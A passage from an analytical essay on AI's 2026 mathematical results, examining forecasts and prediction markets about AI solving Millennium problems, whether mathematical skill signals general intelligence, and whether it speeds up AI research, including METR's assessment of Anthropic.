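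The cost limit looked like the easiest term to meet. OpenAI put the computing cost of each result at under $2,000 (Willison, 2026, *1st August 2026*), less than a fiftieth of the $100,000 limit. But one trader had asked whether the limit should also cover failed attempts. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in 50 succeeds, the average cost per success is $100,000.

The most famous results of 2026 would not have met the terms either. The Riemann hypothesis was proved 20 months after the bet, but Alpöge steered Claude through repeated attempts, so the proof wasn't autonomous. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is not number theory, and Daily Baltic reports an estimated cost of at least $10 million, a hundred times the limit. Litt had conceded before either proof came out. His concession was a sensible judgement about how the models would progress, but it shouldn't count as a case of AI meeting the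 written criteria.

Manifold's traders changed their estimate more slowly than Litt did. The market stood at 63% in October 2025, 56% in December and 63% again in April 2026, two months after Litt, the judge, had said he expected to lose. One sceptical trader put the probability in single digits because models made serious mistakes on any non-standard question. The trader thought that producing 25 pages of original argument without an error would need "a completely different approach", perhaps full integration with Lean. Companies had been working on that integration for some time, and by the autumn models were producing much longer proofs in Lean.

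### Forecasts by Dahlgren and An

In April 2025 Isabel Dahlgren, then a student, wrote in *Will AI replace mathematicians?* (Dahlgren, 2025) that language models "might prove new theorems with no human guidance within just 3 years". Her forecast came true almost two years before that deadline, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture 13 months later with people supplying little more than the question.

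Her best evidence was the AI silver medal at the 2024 Olympiad. The system had written its solutions in Lean, even though there was far less code to learn from in Lean than in most other languages. General models were also doing well in another school contest without special training for mathematics, and she asked what reinforcement learning on more advanced topics might achieve. Her other, weaker reasons included the interest of famous mathematicians and her observation that about 40% of the students in the library had ChatGPT open. She also committed to very little by writing "might", since someone who thought the chance was 20% could have written the same sentence.

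In *Forward looking*, An (2026) predicted in February that by the end of the year, leading AI systems would be better than the median professional mathematician at both writing and checking research-level proofs. The forecast covered proofs in ordinary language, not formal proofs in Lean. An also expected progress to speed up because models could now help generate training data, criticize one another's work and improve the software used to train them.

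The first part has very probably come true. An's test was whether a system could produce more correct proofs than a randomly chosen mathematician in a similar amount of time, across several fields. In October ProofCouncil solved nine of ten First Proof questions from different areas, and it is hard to imagine a typical mathematician doing the same. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) had reported in June that AI fell short of top mathematicians, a much higher standard than the median. However, nobody has given the questions to a random sample of mathematicians, so the comparison is still partly guesswork.

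The second part remains undecided with under a month to go. An said that the forecast would fail if AI checkers broke down on long or unfamiliar proofs. Language models were still missing many errors in May, and in the autumn mathematicians mostly relied on Lean for the longest proofs. An deserves credit for saying in advance what would prove the forecast wrong, but nobody seems to have tested AI against typical human referees on the same papers.

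### Prices on the Millennium problems

A prediction market sells shares that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 22 cents for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 22%. Metaculus instead asks people for probabilities or dates and combines their answers without trading.

Forecasters did well when the deadline was close. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, Metaculus users clearthis and Caracoa asked whether this would happen before July 2025. In November 2024 the median forecast from 73 people was 1%, and no AI system solved one of the problems before the deadline.

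Forecasters did much worse on the Millennium Prize Problems. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one (isinlor, 2020, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*). Forecasters on related Metaculus questions expected the next solution, by anyone, in September 2031 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes ten months after the 38% forecast, and the Riemann proof came 33 years earlier than forecast.

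Metaculus forecasters also expected a solution in 2052 for Yang–Mills, which concerns the mathematics behind the force that holds quarks together, and in 2072 for P versus NP. Both problems are still open, but OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had proved half of the Yang–Mills problem, that the theory exists. *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026) reports that a five-member panel chosen by OpenAI accepted the proof, but that the other half remains unsolved and nobody claims to have settled P versus NP.

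Prices on Manifold were sometimes too inconsistent to mean much. In July 2025 traders gave a 31% chance in *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and 55% for the same years in *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* The same person had created both markets, with nearly identical rules. A trader could have bought "yes" in the first for 31 and "no" in the second for 45, paying 76 for a nearly certain 100. Nobody had closed the gap, probably because so few people were trading and the money wasn't real.

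### Rules that lag behind the mathematics

Some of these forecasts can stay in the 2030s even though AI has already done the mathematics, because the questions set other conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast was December 2033 in January 2025, June 2035 in November 2025 and December 2035 in June 2026. Over the same 17 months, the forecast probability that this would happen before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%.

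Forecasters were thus moving the date later while AI was winning Olympiad gold and disproving famous conjectures. No more than about 20 people had answered the question, so a few cautious newcomers could explain the change. But the question's rules also make a late date defensible despite these results. The Riemann proof doesn't count if steering by an expert means that Claude wasn't independent. The case for counting the Navier–Stokes proof is stronger, since Daily Baltic reports that the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents didn't contribute as subject experts, but a journal still has to publish it, so even someone who had foreseen the exact date of OpenAI's announcement could reasonably have answered 2029.

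One Manifold market had even stricter rules, which barred humans from providing any part of the solution. In February 2026, its traders gave only a 50% chance that these conditions would be met before 2035.

The strictest way to settle a bet is to wait for the prize itself. In June 2026, Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* stood at 13% for an award before 2028 and 38% for one before 2030. Clay's two-year waiting period had already almost ruled out an award before 2028, so the 13% should have been close to zero, and many traders probably hadn't read the rules.

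The contract also excludes counterexamples and disproofs. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that smooth flow can break down, so traders might argue about whether it qualifies even if Clay pays. Clay said in September that the problem appeared to be solved, according to 陳, but Scientific American expected some mathematicians to regard the outside force as a loophole. On 6 December AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that formal verification alone doesn't qualify the Riemann proof for the prize, because mathematicians also have to understand it and so far they don't.

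Olympiad markets had the same weakness. Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* was at 22% in August 2026, a month after two AI systems had achieved perfect scores. The contract depended on two named competitions for AI systems, and neither had declared a winner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this problem in 2021. One of those competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open-source before the contest, and he made clear that his forecast was about ability alone.

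Converting such a price into a forecast of mathematical ability requires estimating how likely a real solution is to satisfy the market's rules in time. If that chance was 60% for the Manifold market that stood at 31%, the implied probability of a solution before 2030 is 0.31/0.6, or about 52%. The 60% is a guess, but taking the price itself as the probability of a solution assumes that the chance is 100%.

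Manifold's *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* has looser rules, requiring only a valid proof of any listed conjecture that most mathematicians accept. In October 2025 its traders gave 18% for a proof before 2027 and 47% for one before 2030. Strict resolution rules can't explain the 18%, so these traders underestimated how fast AI would improve.

### Mechanism, trend or luck

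After an event, it is easy to find someone who predicted it. If 20 people each pick a year at random between 2025 and 2044 for when AI will first solve a Millennium Prize Problem, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them picks 2026 (1 − 0.95²⁰). People also remember and quote successful predictions more often than failed ones, so a list of successes can make optimistic forecasts look more reliable than they were.

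In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, and they were wrong by decades. Their program had already proved some early theorems of *Principia Mathematica*. Much like Szegedy in 2020, they had a mechanism and a working program, so having both isn't enough to make a forecast reliable.

More recent optimists made smaller mistakes. Demis Hassabis's estimate for a Millennium problem was about two months too early. From January 2026, Yang-Hui He predicted that Google DeepMind would announce a solution to Navier–Stokes by the end of the year, but a different company announced one in that time. In October 2025, Manifold's traders gave a 17% chance that AI would prove one of the 129 conjectures by the end of the year, which didn't happen. An's prediction about checking proofs may fail too. Metaculus's forecast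 for the Riemann hypothesis was off by 33 years, a much larger error than any of these.

Tao has the strongest claim to being right for the right reason, since he named the missing tools and developers then added them. Szegedy was right about autoformalization, but there is no sign that he derived his 2030 date from it, so the date was partly luck. Dahlgren mostly followed a trend in contest results and guessed correctly that it would carry over to research. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano because he was less confident that something wouldn't happen, which is a good habit in a new field but explains nothing about mathematics. Besiroglu simply expected faster progress than Litt did.

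Several optimistic predictions are still open, and they will be a fairer test because nobody can select them by their results:

- Richard Borcherds thought, in Dahlgren's account, that AI might surpass human mathematicians within ten years, which means by about 2034.
- Lovre, in *A prediction on AI and mathematics*, would be quite surprised if superhuman AI mathematicians took longer than ten years to arrive, because pure mathematics offers almost unlimited scope for a system to practise against itself.
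- Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi (2026) that he hopes AI and mathematicians can jointly win a Fields Medal by 2030.
- In October 2025 the traders in Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* gave a 19% chance that AI would be able to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists could.

Luong's hope also depends on whether a committee decides that a medal for people can reward work they did with a machine.

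## Does mathematical ability indicate general ability?

The Manifold traders who bet on superhuman problem solving "assuming no AGI yet" had to imagine AI that beats every mathematician but can't do most other intellectual work. Many people doubt that AI would stay that way for long. They claim that AI that can do research mathematics must be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.

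People who link mathematical ability to general ability make two different claims. The first is that mathematical ability is a sign of general ability, because a system that can do mathematical research must already have most of what other intellectual work requires. The second is that training a model on mathematics makes it more generally able, by teaching it to reason better about everything.

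Mathematical ability in AI could indicate general ability without contributing to it. For example, a model might learn mathematics and law separately from the same growing supply of text and computing, so its mathematics would be a sign of its ability in law. Training on mathematics might also help a little with everything and still leave mathematics years ahead of the rest, which would make it a poor sign of general ability. Even if mathematical ability neither indicated nor improved general ability, mathematical AI could bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research.

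### The claim as a conditional forecast

The claim concerns the probability that AGI arrives soon, given that AI has become strong at mathematics. Bayes' rule lets a forecaster calculate this from three other probabilities. The first is the prior probability of AGI by the end of 2029, say 20%. The second is the probability of seeing strong mathematics if AGI is that near. This is high, say 95%, because mathematics is part of the work that AGI has to match. The third, *m*, is the probability of seeing strong mathematics even if AGI isn't that near.

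Now imagine 100 possible futures. AGI is near in 20 of them, and 19 of those 20 have strong mathematics. If *m* is 50%, so do 40 of the other 80, and AGI is near in 19 of the 59 futures with strong mathematics, or 32%. If *m* is 10%, only eight of the other 80 do, and the answer is 19 out of 27, or 70%. In general, the probability is

0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + *m* × 0.8).

Few people would dispute the 95%, so most of the disagreement is about *m*, or how easily mathematics comes without the rest.

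Forecasters can't choose *m* freely after the event, because their earlier forecasts for mathematics constrain it. If AGI had a 20% chance, and strong mathematics a 95% chance given AGI, then an *m* of 50% implies a 59% overall chance of strong mathematics, and an *m* of 10% implies 27%. Someone who gave strong mathematics only a 10% chance can't have accepted both the 20% and the 95%, which together imply at least 19%. That person might have given AGI 5%, and seeing strong mathematics would then raise their forecast for AGI to 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.10, or 48%. By their own earlier numbers, the people most surprised in 2026 should often have raised their AGI forecasts the most.

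They can avoid this conclusion by saying that they misjudged *m*, and that mathematics was easier for AI than they thought. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, considers such replies mostly "cope". He quotes Nate Soares, who accepts that the hypothesis may have been easier than expected but worries that far more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier to find than expected. That is a good reason to be less confident in general. But a surprise about proofs should change estimates most for work that resembles proving theorems, and much less for work such as running a business.

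Forecasters also need to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Someone who settled on 20% after the Navier–Stokes proof has already accounted for much of the year's progress. They cannot repeat the calculation for each famous theorem either, because once AI had solved one, it was more likely to solve others whether or not AGI was near.

### Szegedy's path through mathematics

Christian Szegedy (2019) predicted that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, in a draft of *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, which he published in 2020. He thought the best chance of achieving this was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

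Szegedy argues that everything people can specify precisely is mathematics, so reasoning about a computer program or a physical model is mathematical reasoning too. A system that can learn any area of mathematics should therefore be able to learn any science, once someone has formalized it. He thinks a system that could learn virtually any area of mathematics would be "a convincing demonstration of artificial general intelligence", though one built for a single area would prove little.

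He also expected the training itself to produce general abilities. To learn from human mathematics, a system has to read papers written in ordinary language, look up definitions and fill in missing steps. Better reading would give it more statements to practise on, and better reasoning would let it fill larger gaps. Developers could build the resulting reasoning engine into other systems, including some that write software.

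AI came close to passing the breadth test in 2026, at least for proving theorems, but models still fell short at many ordinary jobs. The argument is weakest in its condition "once someone has formalized that science precisely". Doctors and negotiators mostly work with facts that nobody has formalized, and deciding which facts matter is a large part of the job. Szegedy recognized a similar problem within mathematics. He knew of no way to steer an automatic search towards interesting theorems, and expected people to keep posing the questions. His later aim sounds narrower. TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* describes it as training models to surpass human scientists "in specialized domains".

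AI also developed in a different order from the one he proposed. Companies first built general language models, then trained them heavily on mathematics. Current models could therefore read a contract or hold a conversation before they could do research mathematics, so these abilities aren't evidence that mathematics produces general ability.

### Yudkowsky's warning sign

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, which he thinks includes building better AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Weapons need 90% enrichment,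 but the same process may reach that level.

Others had named similar signs. Häggström quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis "is not one I'd want to meet". In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic would be when AI solved Millennium problems. He objects to people who choose a new threshold each time AI passes the old one.

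Naming a problem in advance makes the evidence stronger. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems for its October release, so it isn't surprising that some of those it solved were famous. Yudkowsky says that after the earlier results one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. That is harder to argue for a problem that people chose years earlier because they thought it was hard. Some selection remains, though. Alpöge's timeline of the work starts with one of OpenAI's October results, which suggests that he pursued the hypothesis when it had begun to look approachable.

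But people who named the hypothesis in advance were only recording their belief that *m* was low, and they may have been wrong. Yudkowsky's statement is narrower than the claim that AGI is near, since it covers only work with a definite test. To conclude that AGI is near, he must also assume that AI research has such a test and will lead to systems that can do everything else.

### Hilton's gap between mathematics and jobs

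Jacob Hilton, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2025 that *m* could be high. His essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period of several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, when AI is "vastly superhuman" at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he meant that it could settle in a couple of hours any question that a human mathematician could settle in ten years. He deliberately left out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development.

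His main reason was that computers can check mathematics automatically with little computation. In board games and video games, such checking had led to superhuman AI after fairly little research. Mathematics also needed a way to generate varied problems at every level of difficulty and reliable translation of ordinary mathematics into formal language, both of which he thought were within reach.

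Most jobs have nothing like this. It can take months to find out whether someone has managed a business well, and the answer is still debatable. Hilton expected companies to eventually collect slow, expensive feedback from the real world, and thought setting this up might put most jobs two to five years or more behind mathematics. As a rough check, he also noted that AI companies had revenue equal to about 0.01% of world output in 2025. If that share grew tenfold in four years, as OpenAI projected for its own revenue, and tenfold again in the next four, it would be only about 1% in 2033.

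One commenter doubted that formal translation would be needed, and suggested that if models learned to check ordinary written proofs reliably, they might apply the same skill to other work that is fairly easy to check, such as much of software engineering. Hilton agreed that easily checked software would stay close to mathematics but thought that most work in the economy was harder to check. The 2026 results partly support the commenter, since fewer than half of OpenAI's October results had a complete Lean proof at first. Companies haven't published enough about their training to show how much formal checking contributed to the rest.

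Hilton was also sceptical of the causal version. He thought mathematics might improve other abilities, but that this would matter less as models became superhuman and relied on specialist intuitions. He noted that specialized mathematical ability doesn't seem to carry over much in people, and that skills generally carry over less in machine learning.

### Marcus and the comparison with Deep Blue

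The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects AI's new mathematical skill to stay mostly in areas where computers can check the work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), he writes that the proof needed months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and relied on Lean and Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no such library or equivalent of a valid proof. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which was amazing but didn't generalize to much else.

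His argument fits the Riemann proof better than the other mathematical results of 2026. OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture after people gave it little more than the question, and mathematicians checked the argument by reading it. The comparison with Deep Blue is also loose, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software and answers medical questions.

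Marcus also points out that the proof barely moved the price of Anthropic's stock. If investors had seen it as a sign that AGI was near, they should have pushed the price up. This is weak evidence, because he wrote two days after the announcement and investors may already have expected fast progress.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI may be close, but one of his observations supports Hilton. He notes that AI companies have been training their models to act independently in the real world as well as to do research, and superhuman research came first. Neglect of everything except mathematics therefore can't explain the gap. If the gap lasts, Williams writes, we could have the odd situation of models that solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

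### Experiments on training

Researchers can test the causal version by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring how its other scores change. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) first examined more than 20 existing models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

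To isolate the effect of the training method, they trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with each method, using the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions from a larger model, and the other got a reward whenever its final answer was right. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks of each kind.

| Benchmarks | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
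|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but its four scores average 51.0.)

With reinforcement learning, the model gained 26 points in mathematics and 21 in other reasoning. These similar gains overstate how broadly the improvement transferred, because about two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The other three benchmarks rose by an average of less than 10 points, and the one with medical questions rose by only 2.6. The starting score of 10.7 is so low that the untrained model may often have failed to answer in the required form, in which case part of the improvement has little to do with planning.

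*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. A company therefore can't assume that improving a model's mathematics will improve its other abilities, even if it did for another model.

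They suggest that training mostly changes how often a model uses the strategies it already has. They had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the later answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the earlier 16, so training also brought out strategies that were rare or perhaps new. If so, a model gets better at a new task if the task suits the strategies that mathematical training rewards, and worse if it needs strategies that the model now uses less often.

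A similar pattern appears within mathematics. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared practice examples that used the same method as the target problems with examples that shared only their topic. The examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons. If this holds more widely, mathematical training should help most with work such as programming, which uses similar reasoning, and least with work such as negotiation.

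### Why mathematics may be the easiest skill to bring out

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured transfer in both directions by training a small Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects and testing it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
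| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model's mathematics score rose by at least 18 points whatever it was trained on. Training on mathematics, however, raised its science score only a third as much as training on science did, and its logic score only about an eighth as much as training on logic did. Mathematics training could even lower the science score, which was 25.4% when the model trained on science first and mathematics second, compared with 38.3% after science alone.

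Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's original training text contained so much mathematics that almost any training in reasoning brought out the skill. Two other experiments fit this explanation. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), after a model was trained only on puzzles, the share of very hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), which covers six subjects, concludes that reinforcement learning tends to draw out existing knowledge in mathematics, code and science, and is more likely to build new skills in subjects that were rarer in the original training text.

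If mathematics improves under almost any training, strong mathematical ability is likely to appear whether or not the other abilities do, so *m* is high in the Bayesian calculation.

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on work that is hard to check. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each. They trained some on mathematics, with a reward for right answers, and others on open-ended conversation, with a reward from a second model that had learned what people prefer. Programming scores rose from 58.5% to 82.9% after training on mathematics and to 82.3% after training on conversation, although neither group had trained much on programming.

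Training on mathematics improved the model's conversation, but less than training on conversation did. On one benchmark, a judge preferred the untrained model's replies to a rival's 4.3% of the time. This rose to 29.9% after training on mathematics and 61.2% after training on conversation. Training on mathematics thus produced about 45% of the gain from training on conversation, and about 71% on a second benchmark. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did little better than the mathematics model, reaching 30.3% on the first benchmark.

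The conversation-trained model also did almost as well in mathematics as the mathematics-trained one, scoring 79.2% on a standard test compared with 79.8%. Both results are evidence against the idea that training in mathematics is a special route to general reasoning. Training in mathematics improves performance on other tasks, but so does training in conversation, and mathematics helps less on tasks with no definite right answer.

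These experiments trained fairly small models (3 to 32 billion parameters, where reported), mostly on problems at or below Olympiad level. AI companies train much larger models on many subjects at once, so the experiments are better evidence of where mathematical training helps than of how much it helps the best models of 2026.

### Correlations between benchmarks

Models that score well in mathematics usually score well on other benchmarks too, but the strength of the correlation depends heavily on which models are compared. Yin and colleagues report scores for 12 models. Across all 12, the correlation between one mathematics benchmark and the first conversation benchmark works out at about 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among the eight they trained by reinforcement learning, it is only 0.08.

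The first figure is high because the 12 include an untrained model and two poorly trained ones, which were weak at both mathematics and conversation. The second is low partly because the eight had almost the same mathematics scores, between 77.6% and 81.0%. But their conversation scores ranged from 29.9% to 61.2%, so knowing that one of these models was good at mathematics would not have helped much to predict how well it could hold a conversation.

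Comparisons across several years have the same problem as the 0.74 figure. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at mathematics, law and programming because companies improved all three with more computing power and better data. The scores therefore rise together even if a breakthrough in one subject would not improve the others.

Comparing models of the same generation avoids this. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics and came a close second in software. But software is largely checkable, so even a close match between mathematical and software ability wouldn't show that mathematical ability predicts ability at work that isn't checkable.

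### How the best mathematical models do on hard-to-check work

The most direct evidence is Hong's test, in which no leading model did office work to the standard Epoch expects of its staff. But office work differs from writing a proof in many ways, and the models may have failed because they didn't know enough about the organization, rather than because the work was hard to check.

Mathematics allows a cleaner comparison because the same system has to prove a theorem, which experts or computers can check, and explain it, which is a matter of judgement. ProofCouncil got most of its October proofs right but often explained them badly, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis but failed to produce a version that people could read. Both systems were extremely strong in the subject but still much worse at explanation, which has no clear test.

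In August, Gowers (2026) inferred in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that models weren't yet better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He reasoned that, given their speed, such models would have produced far more than the ten results OpenAI had just announced. OpenAI released hundreds of results two months later, but these answered questions that people had posed. Models have not produced new theories in similar numbers.

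Mathematics turned out to be a weaker sign of general ability than many people expected, and a comment Daniel Litt made in July 2025 helps to explain why. He said that the obstacles to autonomous mathematical research included many that kept AI from doing other jobs: difficulty with long contexts, long-range planning and consistency, unclear rewards, and too little training data (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2025). If so, AI that did research mathematics would have overcome obstacles to much other work as well. But models could partly get around these obstacles because proofs come with a clear reward and divide into lemmas, advantages that most jobs lack.

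Snider gives the best reason to think that some of the ability is general. He says that Claude can now work unsupervised for weeks, and that it kept working on the Riemann hypothesis without giving up or steering Alpöge towards an easier problem. Such persistence would be useful in almost any job. It is unclear how much of it came from Claude, because Alpöge guided the search.

Overall, the evidence makes an *m* of 40% or 50% more plausible than one of 10%. At those values, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 rises from 20% to between 32% and 37%. That is a large increase for one line of evidence, but AGI by then would still be less likely than not.

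Theory building would be a stronger sign than more proofs. No program can check whether a new definition is worth having, so a company that taught a model to invent good ones would probably have found a way to train other skills that are hard to check. Suppose the forecaster now puts the probability of AGI at 32%, and gives AI a 90% chance of building important theories by 2029 if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. If AI did build such theories, the probability of AGI would rise to 0.288 / (0.288 + 0.136), or 68%. The 90% and 20% are guesses, but the second should be well below *m*.

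## Could mathematical ability speed up AI research?

Mathematical ability could bring AGI closer even if it is a poor sign of general ability, because AI companies could use it to build better models. For this to happen, AI that proves theorems would have to find better algorithms and training methods, these would have to speed up AI research, and faster research would have to produce stronger AI. If the stronger AI were also better at research, the cycle could repeat.

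Experts disagree about how much AI will change AI research in general. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues) describes some observers who expect companies to automate it fully, perhaps with a rapid rise in AI's abilities, and others who consider using AI in research mundane. There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up research at one company, but very little evidence that theorem proving is the reason.

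### From theorems to faster programs

A better algorithm helps AI research only if it saves time on real computers. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its program-writing system, had found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made one component of the software that trains Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. A component that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

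AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 needed 49. Language models spend most of their computing on multiplying matrices, but the savings Google reported came from the scheduling rule and the faster component. AlphaEvolve found both by testing many versions of a program and keeping the fast ones, which doesn't require proving anything.

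The best-known algorithms that AI found in 2026 are mostly of theoretical interest. One computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* data points. Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims…* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI proved that about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough in the standard theoretical model, and that no method in that model can use fewer.

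For a million data points, log *n* is about 20, so the new formula gives fewer operations by a factor of about 4.5. But both formulas leave out a constant factor. If the new method's constant is more than 4.5 times the old one's, the new method will be slower at this size. Even a practical version would do little for language models, since they rarely need Fourier transforms.

Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* describes another result, a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network. Its main ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, which researchers had sought for decades. Older methods were already so close that the difference hardly matters for any real network.

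Some of the year's greatest results in computer science, such as VP ≠ VNP and the Unique Games Conjecture, can't make programs faster, because they set limits on what fast algorithms can do. They might save researchers from looking for algorithms that don't exist, which is a much smaller benefit.

Better training methods would matter more to AI companies than any of these algorithms, but theorems are of limited help in finding them. Researchers understand so little about why language models work that they usually have to try a new training method to find out whether it is better. Even if a model could prove any theorem about training, someone would still have to work out which theorem describes what happens in a real model.

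Companies may be using better results that they haven't published. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says Anthropic has sometimes called improvements in algorithms and model design "compute multipliers". A company would want to keep a large multiplier secret from its competitors, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that AI hasn't found any.

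### If a fifth of the work became instant

Suppose that proofs and algorithm design take up 20% of the time in AI research, and that AI makes this part instant. The other 80% takes as long as before, so research runs 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. If AI instead made the 20% ten times faster, research would run 1/(0.8 + 0.02), or 1.22, times as fast, which is almost all of the benefit of making it instant. To double the speed of research, AI would have to eliminate half of all the work.

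The 20% is only an illustration, and the calculation leaves out that a new algorithm can speed up other parts of the work. If experiments take half the time and a better algorithm makes them run 1.1 times as fast, the overall speedup rises from 1.25 to about 1.33 times. Mathematics would have a much larger effect only if it produced an algorithm that made experiments much faster.

Computing power is a further limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

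software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

If research labour becomes 1.25 times as productive and computing power stays the same, software progress speeds up by a factor of 1.25^0.55, or 1.13. AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power. Cotra's estimates imply that software provides between half and two-thirds of overall progress, so AI would improve only about 7–9% faster. That is far too small a gain to bring AGI forward by years within a three-year forecast.

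### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

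METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anthropic did give METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's combined benchmark index. METR measured how much faster the scores had risen since October 2025.

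| Estimate | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Main analysis with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 figure. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the result also depends on which models METR included and how it assumed task difficulty varies. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

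METR's overall judgement also relies on evidence that outsiders can't check. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

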